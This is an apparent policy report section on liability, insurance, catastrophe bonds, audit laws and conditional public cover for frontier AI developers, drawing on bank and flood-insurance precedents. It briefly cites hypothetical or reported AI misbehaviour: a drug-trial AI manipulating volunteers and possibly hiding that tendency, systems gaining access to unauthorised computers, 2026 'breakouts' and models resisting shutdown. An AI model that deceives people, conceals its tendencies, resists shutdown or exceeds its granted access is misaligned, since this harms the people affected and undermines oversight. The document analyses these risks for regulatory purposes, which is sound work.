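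Trout's own review found that insurers do badly with dangers they haven't thought of. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and got through COVID-19 fairly well, while business-interruption insurers hadn't expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. AI seems likely to cause losses that insurers haven't anticipated, too. Trout suggests requiring insurers to work through disaster scenarios regularly, since a danger is easier to price once someone has identified it.

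A mutual would also have little reason to raise the industry's standards if courts used them to judge whether each developer had been negligent, because keeping them low could save it money. Trout therefore wants strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would impose it on the most advanced developers by treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity. The bill takes the opposite approach to the Illinois liability shield.

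A $2 billion policy wouldn't change what a developer had to lose from a $100 billion disaster. If the mutual made AI safer, it would do so mainly by employing engineers to inspect its members. It might struggle to stay independent with perhaps five members, all rivals, although Trout thinks no single company could dominate its board.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors might take on risks that are too large for insurers. A catastrophe bond pays them high interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue them. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money, protect it from the developer's bankruptcy, and use it to help pay for the damage after a disaster. Developers with better safety ratings would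 pay less interest.

The essay guesses that disasters would use up an average of 2 per cent of the investors' money a year. Investors want much more than their expected loss for a risk so poorly understood, so developers would pay 10 to 14 per cent a year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, the bonds would raise $350 million to $500 million.

At this scale the effect on safety would be small. A developer with $100 million of bonds would save $4 million a year by moving from the worst rate to the best. According to the essay, leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. Few would therefore change their plans to save $4 million. The essay also says the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if governments required the bonds. Growth on that scale would make the saving up to about ten times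 larger.

The contract must also define what counts as a disaster. It could pay only after a court awards damages, which is accurate but might take years. It could pay when instruments detect a particular event, such as an AI system gaining access to more computers than it should have. This would be faster but might miss a real disaster or pay out for a harmless event. Or it could pay whenever the whole industry's losses pass a set total. That avoids arguments about who was at fault, but a careful developer's investors would pay for a careless developer's losses.

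Supporters hope the price of the bonds would show what investors think the risk is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* questions this, because outsiders know much less than developers do and somebody would still have to carry out a costly assessment before a sale. It adds that such bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance. AI Frontiers argues that even a failed sale would be informative, since it would suggest the danger was greater than developers had assumed. But a sale might also fail just because investors didn't want a complicated product that would lose money at the same time as their technology shares.

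### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a law under which the other leading developers would cover any damages that the responsible developer couldn't pay. He borrows the idea from American insurance, where the surviving insurers in a state contribute to the claims of one that has failed. Riskier companies would pay a larger share, and he suggests estimating riskiness from things like computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

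Suppose five equally risky developers can each pay up to $100 billion, and one causes $300 billion of damage. It pays $100 billion and the others pay $50 billion each. Its own loss is the same as before, so the law doesn't directly make it more careful, but its rivals now share the losses. In the worked model, reducing the chance of an accident from 1 per cent to a third of that would cost about $1.1 billion. The developer that caused the damage would save only $0.7 billion in expected losses, so it would have no financial reason to do it. Its rivals would save $1.3 billion between them, so they would have a reason to pay for the work or press for it.

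Friedman hopes rivals would respond by sharing safety tools and agreeing on common standards, and he would exempt these agreements from competition law if necessary. He takes moral hazard seriously, since a company might gamble if it knew others would share its losses. His main answer is to have the responsible company exhaust its own money before anyone else pays, like a huge deductible. He hesitates over this because a failing company might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous buyer might take over its technology. In those cases he would consider letting the company survive, and would have it repay the others over time.

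That exception looks dangerous. Any developer in trouble would claim to be close to a breakthrough, and owners who expected to keep their company would have much less reason to be careful. The scheme could also undermine Sacks's argument that others would replace a failed developer. If one company's disaster took $50 billion from each of its rivals, they might all need help at once, which is when a rescue is most likely. A limit on each rival's yearly payment, like the one for nuclear reactors, would reduce this danger but would make victims wait for compensation.

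### Paying for near misses

The proposals so far depend on someone estimating the risk in advance or paying after a catastrophe. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would have courts act in between, when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, though nobody told it to deceive anyone. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. A more capable system might have hidden this tendency until it could do much worse, so Weil would make those responsible pay for the risk of a catastrophe as well as for the patients' injuries.

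Weil would charge developers for near misses through punitive damages, which courts already use to make wrongdoers pay more than their victims lost. Suppose a type of catastrophe would cost $5 trillion and there are 1,000 near misses for each one. Charging $5 billion per near miss would make developers face the full expected cost, and a large developer could pay it. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the charge would have to be $500 billion, which no developer could pay. Weil accepts that the approach fails if near misses are rare, and says governments might then need to approve models before release, as they do medicines.

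We can't yet tell which case we are in. The breakouts of 2026 suggest that near misses of some sort are common. But most of those breakouts may have had little to do with the kinds of failure that would cause a catastrophe, and there has been no catastrophe to compare them with.

Trout raises four objections to Weil's approach in his 2024 paper. Punitive damages for harm that didn't happen would be new and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The smaller harms that accompany catastrophic risks may be hard to find. Juries would make rough and inconsistent guesses about the size of the risk. And a developer facing such unpredictable awards might do better to hire good lawyers than to improve its testing. Weil agrees that courts would need better ways to estimate the risk, and wants safety researchers to develop them. His approach has one advantage over a fee, because a jury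 would have evidence about a system that had already misbehaved, while experts surveyed beforehand would have to judge how a new system might misbehave.

Large damages for near misses would also give developers a reason to hide these incidents. Trout describes how some cyber insurers, after a breach, have supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. Developers would need to face a bigger penalty for concealing an incident than for causing one. Current penalties are far below that, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's law on reporting AI risks caps penalties at $1 million.

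Damages and insurance requirements are also less effective across borders. A developer may have no assets in the country where its system did the harm, which would leave a court there unable to collect. Weil suggests treaties requiring countries to enforce one another's judgments. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) compares the international schemes that compensate people for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, and asks whether the public should underwrite a private technology whose benefits are less clearly shared than those of vaccines. Tran doesn't propose a binding agreement on AI, considering the political obstacles too large.

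## Attaching conditions to public cover or withholding it

A government can't charge developers according to their risk unless someone can estimate that risk. It may still be able to check whether a company takes particular precautions, and help only the companies that do. Or it can announce in advance that it won't cover certain risks. Governments have attached conditions to cover for banks and flood-prone towns, and have refused cover on parts of the American coast.

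### What banks do in return for protection

American banks pay premiums for deposit insurance, but they must also meet a capital requirement, among other rules. It makes the owners put in a minimum amount of their own money, which they lose before anyone else loses anything. In the earlier two-plan example, a fully guaranteed bank with assets of 100 gambled when its owners had put in 10, but would have chosen the safe plan if they had put in more than 12. A regulator who required 15 would have led that bank to choose the safe plan without charging it anything.

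But suppose the owners then find a riskier plan, which leaves the assets worth either 130 or 66 with equal odds. They have put in 15, so the bank owes 85. They expect 22.5 from the riskier plan and 19 from the safe one, so they gamble again, and the state expects to lose 9.5. To make them prefer the safe plan, the regulator would now have to require them to put in more than 22.

Regulators try to limit risk-taking by requiring banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, but they sort assets into broad classes. The banks that Duchin and Sosyura studied could therefore look safer on paper after the 2008 rescue. *Bailed-out banks issued riskier loans* (2011) reports Denis Sosyura's observation that a bank wanting more risk could have lent more to everybody. But more lending would have required more capital. The banks instead met the capital requirement and took more risk within asset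 classes, where the rules didn't measure it. In their slides, Duchin and Sosyura concluded that moral hazard had outweighed the government's monitoring.

Supervision is meant to catch what the ratios miss, since examiners who read the loan files can tell sound borrowers from shaky ones. They also have to make the bank act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

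### Rules for towns on the flood plain

The federal flood insurance programme attaches its conditions to towns instead of homeowners. A town that joins must require a permit for any building on its mapped flood plain, the land with at least a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year. The lowest floor of a new house there must be at or above the height that a 1 per cent flood would reach. The owner of an older house must raise it too once repairs or renovations cost at least half its value.

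These conditions are much easier to check than a bank's loans, because anyone can measure the height of a floor. The weakness is that local officials enforce them against their own neighbours. An inspector who puts the damage at 49 per cent of a house's value instead of 51 can save a family tens of thousands of dollars.

FEMA can suspend a town from the federal flood insurance programme if it doesn't enforce the rules, but then nobody in the town can buy or renew a federal policy, including the families that obeyed. A smaller penalty can be hard to impose too. In March 2024 FEMA told Lee County in Florida and several of its towns that residents would lose a 25 per cent discount on their flood insurance, partly because of building without permits after Hurricane Ian. Four months later, after protests and new paperwork, FEMA let most of these places keep the discount.

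That discount comes from the Community Rating System, which rewards towns for doing more than the minimum. Residents get 5 to 45 per cent off their premiums, depending on how many points the town has earned. More than 1,500 communities take part, and they hold over 70 per cent of federal flood policies, according to ENR's *FEMA program called successful at creating incentives for community flood risk reduction*.

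Researchers disagree about how much flood damage the system prevents. *Flood Insurance and Claims* (Frimpong, Petrolia and colleagues, 2019) examined every community in the flood programme in Alabama and Mississippi from 1998 to 2014. Taking part led more people to buy insurance, but flood claims fell only in some communities. Gourevitch and Pinter (2022) report that the drop was about 6 per cent in class 5 communities (class 1 is the best), with no effect in the four classes below. They also cite a study by Highfield and Brody that found reductions of more than 40 per cent.

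The difference matters because the discounts cost money. Residents of a town in the fifth class normally get 25 per cent off their premiums. If they would otherwise pay $1 million a year and claim the same amount on average, the discount costs $250,000 a year. Cutting claims by 6 per cent would save $60,000, while cutting them by 40 per cent would save $400,000. Neither figure includes damage avoided at uninsured homes, which better drainage or an open flood plain would also protect.

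Towns that join may also have been more careful already, or may have joined just after a bad flood. Cano Pecharroman, in *Assessing community flood adaptation capacity to reduce flood losses*, tried to allow for this by matching participants with similar towns and comparing how each changed over time. Contrary to earlier work, she found mixed evidence. Another reason for doubt is that towns earn points for telling residents about floods as well as for making them safer, so a town can earn a modest discount largely by sending out leaflets. That would fit the finding that the lower classes don't reduce claims.

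The system probably increases insurance cover, and the more demanding towns probably prevent some damage. But the evidence doesn't justify assuming that every discount pays for itself.

### Coasts that Congress refused to cover

The Coastal Barrier Resources Act of 1982 instead withholds public cover. Congress mapped largely undeveloped stretches of coast, many of them on barrier islands, which are strips of sand that storms regularly reshape. The act made these areas ineligible for federal flood insurance, most federal spending on infrastructure such as roads and bridges, and most disaster aid. People can still build there with private money.

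Druckenmiller, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Development Incentives in Risky Areas Promotes Climate Adaptation*, studied what happened to this land. They used machine learning and matching to compare each excluded tract with land that was similar in ways that usually predict building, but where the federal government kept paying. The difference should show the effect of the exclusion.

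After more than 40 years, development in the excluded areas was 83 per cent less dense than on comparable land, while development next to them was 37 per cent denser (Claims Journal, *Removing U.S. Subsidies Curbed Building in Climate Risk Zones, Study Finds*, 2024). If an excluded tract and its neighbour would each have had 100 houses without the exclusion, the excluded tract now has 17 and the neighbour has 137. In that case, 37 of the 83 missing houses, or 45 per cent, were built next door, and the rest were built elsewhere or not at all. The real share depends on how large the neighbouring areas are.

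Development that moves next door isn't a failure of the policy if it is safer there, as Druckenmiller and colleagues think. The neighbouring areas also had relatively high property values, probably because the empty coast protects them from storms. The study found substantial savings to the flood insurance programme. With 83 per cent less development there is much less to flood, so a fall in claims is unlikely to mean only that flooded owners had no policies.

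The main doubt is whether the land was empty in 1982 for reasons the matching missed, such as having no bridge or owners who didn't want to sell. If so, some of the gap would have existed anyway. Still, the estimate would have to be several times too large for the true effect to be small, and it is much larger than the effect of cheap flood insurance on where people live.

### Why this refusal has lasted

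Governments often promise not to help and then help. Druckenmiller and colleagues note in a supplement to their study that the 1982 Coastal Barrier Resources Act passed with overwhelming support in Congress, but even popular laws can fail after a hurricane. This one has survived many hurricanes. In November 2024 Congress renewed it and added 294,000 acres, for a total of 3.8 million, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Thoughts From Engineers*.

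The most likely reason is that Congress refused before people had built. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, officials gave in because 100 houses justified a $5 million levee. If the refusal keeps 83 of those houses from being built, a flood does only $1.36 million of damage to the other 17, and later officials have no good reason to build the levee. The refusal is therefore easier to keep when more people believe it. A promise not to rescue a bank that already has ten million customers does not become easier to keep in this way.

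Buyers also learn that they can't get a federal flood policy when they arrange the purchase, which may be years before a storm. By contrast, a minister who has promised not to rescue a bank has to keep that promise in the middle of a panic.

The act also requires officials to refuse only some kinds of help. It allows emergency work to save lives, so they don't have to abandon people in danger. Neighboring owners and coastal counties, whose tax base grew, benefit from the refusal and will defend it. Other governments can still undermine it. Resources for the Future's *Fewer Federal Incentives May Help At-Risk Communities Adapt to Climate Change* mentions increased subsidies that made up for the missing federal ones.

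### What a government could withhold from AI developers

A condition works only if the government has something the developer wants and is willing to withdraw it. Public contracts are the easiest benefit to withdraw, because a government could buy AI models only from developers that pass an outside audit and switch to a rival when one fails. But a $200 million contract is only 1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year. Losing the contract would matter more if private customers followed the government's lead. The threat to switch would be less credible if an agency came to rely too heavily on one company's model.

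Resilience money mostly goes to laboratories, hospitals and utilities, so its conditions have to apply to them. A grant to a water company could require it to install security patches promptly and keep manual controls. Such conditions address the company's moral hazard but not the developer's. A government has more influence over a developer that takes part in the programme. Britain, for example, could accept model credits only from companies that let the AI Security Institute test their systems before release.

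Threat information is hard to withhold, because if an intelligence agency learns that thieves are about to steal a developer's model, keeping quiet would endanger everyone the thieves might attack with it. Asking for information in return is more realistic. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 paired the clearinghouse for software flaws with a system for reviewing advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Both are voluntary, so companies can take part in the clearinghouse without submitting to the review.

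Liability relief could be worth much more to a developer than a contract, which makes it the strongest incentive and the most dangerous. In the worked model, a developer that could lose $100 billion spent $4.6 billion on safety and expected to lose another $1 billion in accidents. The government could excuse the developer from all liability on the condition that it spend $5.6 billion on safety. The developer would be no worse off, the chance of an accident would fall from 1 per cent to 0.37 per cent, and the expected harm from $5 billion to about $1.8 billion.

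That works only if the money is spent on work that prevents accidents. If half of it goes on documents and tests that impress an auditor but prevent nothing, the chance of an accident rises to 6 per cent and the expected harm to $30 billion, six times what it was with no deal. The developer would have met the condition in the same way the aided banks did, and would no longer have liability as a reason to be careful. A government that can't tell real safety work from paperwork should keep developers liable and use conditions only in addition to liability.

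A refusal like the coastal one would have to come before many people depended on the risky activity. For instance, a government could announce that a utility which lets an AI agent run its controls without a person's approval will get no repair grants or regulatory protection. The utility would know this when it made the decision. Emergency crews would still restore power after an accident because the customers hadn't chosen the agent, so the government could credibly refuse only money that goes to the owners.

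Many of the houses that people would have built on excluded coastal land went up on safer land nearby. But AI activity that avoids a condition could move somewhere worse, such as a country with weaker rules or a small company that is not audited.

### The audit laws and the White House accord

Several governments have already imposed rules of this kind, though most aren't conditions on help, because developers must follow them whether or not they benefit from public defences.

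| Rule | What it asks of the largest developers | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No compulsory audit | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | No compulsory audit | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Yearly independent audit | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
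| EU rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report incidents | The European Commission can evaluate a model itself | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Controls, an internal team, an auditor and a board committee | An auditor or evaluator that the company chooses | Voluntary, with first target dates on 31 December 2026 |

The three state laws are very similar apart from the audits (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit rule applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). This spares small companies the expense, but it also exempts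 the developers with the least to lose in court, because small companies are the most likely to be unable to pay damages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together set a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois auditors will check whether each developer follows its own published framework. A developer can fail its audit if it promises to stop training whenever a model resists shutdown, but it can hardly fail if it promises to "consider appropriate measures". The audit could therefore reward vague promises, just as the capital rules rewarded shaky loans in a broad class. The frameworks are public, though, so insurers, customers and courts can see who has promised little.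 Even an audit of modest promises is much better than none, because it makes it harder for a company to announce precautions and then skip them.

The auditor's independence matters too. Before 2008, the firms selling mortgage securities paid the credit rating agencies, which gave many of those securities top ratings. An AI auditor that wants its contract renewed has a similar incentive to be lenient. California has passed laws to set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This should help if it makes validation worth more to an auditor than any one client.

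The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, which is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Losing the European market is close to losing a licence, and in the worked model the fear of losing a licence kept a developer fairly careful even with public defences. We don't yet know whether the Commission would withdraw a model that millions of Europeans use at work.

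The weakest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its "four layers of controls and audits". The company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks both, and an independent committee of the board oversees them all. Evidence from the 2008 rescue gives some support to the last layer. Duchin and Sosyura found that risk rose more at banks with weaker governance, measured partly by the board's expertise and whether the chief executive also chaired it.

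But the accord commits its signatories to little. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former reviewer of foreign investments, compares it with the agreements that the government makes before letting foreigners buy sensitive American companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, wording that a government lawyer would strike out because nobody can break such a promise. According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, noted that companies can define safety for themselves and face no consequences for breaches.

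The accord has since become a little easier to check, because outsiders will at least be able to see which companies miss its new deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

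A company that failed to meet one of the accord's conditions would lose no contract, permit or legal protection. The government could change this at little cost by offering the clearinghouse's benefit, which now comes with hardly any conditions, only to companies that meet the accord's. There may already be one indirect penalty. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor would be an obvious target.

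Congress may replace voluntary promises with law. Two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and the original bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also require audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-sponsor hadn't agreed to the changes, but the Democrats won both houses in November, so some version has a better chance of passing in 2027.

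### Helping victims without helping careless developers

A government that can't enforce conditions on developers can choose defences, such as backup generators, vaccine stocks and spare parts for the power grid, that limit the damage from an accident without much reducing the developers' own losses. In the worked model, halving the damage from a $500 billion accident didn't change the precautions of a developer that could lose only $100 billion.

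American AI companies have disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use, though federal agencies concluded on 2 December 2026 that there was no immediate, widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies want banks, hospitals and energy companies to upgrade faster, before criminals get similar tools. Better encryption protects a hospital whichever model an attacker uses. The upgrade also removes little of a developer's reason to be careful, because the developer would probably never have paid for most of the damage from broken encryption.

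For smaller accidents, reducing the victims' losses also reduces the developer's. Suppose the same developer must separately guard against a second kind of accident, which would do $50 billion of damage. It could pay the whole bill, so it accepts a 2 per cent chance of the accident, and the expected harm is $1 billion. If generators halve the damage, they also halve the bill, so the developer lets the chance rise to 4 per cent and the expected harm is still $1 billion. For the $500 billion accident, the generators cut the expected harm from $5 billion to $2.5 billion. Across both kinds, the developer's weaker precautions offset only $0.5 billion of a $3 billion benefit, or 17 per cent, because most of the expected harm comes from accidents too big for it to pay for.

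Paying victims raises a similar problem if the payment replaces their right to sue, as it largely did for claims against the airlines after the September 2001 attacks. Many American courts avoid this problem by ignoring help from other sources when they calculate damages. The state could then recover its payment from the award, so that nobody is paid twice. The rule doesn't help with generators, because nobody can sue over a death that the generators prevented.

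Some shared defences also stop accidents directly. If a government provides software that detects a runaway agent in a hospital's network, the government can't protect the patients without also saving the developer from a lawsuit. But it can require the hospital to report what the software catches, so that the developer at least risks its reputation. Without such a rule, good detection could hide a developer's carelessness.

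Help for victims can also influence what a developer releases, even if it doesn't change what the developer would pay after an accident. A company with a model that can break common encryption might hold it back until banks have upgraded, which is sensible because the upgrade makes the release much safer. But large banks can probably upgrade years before a small-town water company, so a developer that waited only for the banks would leave the town exposed.
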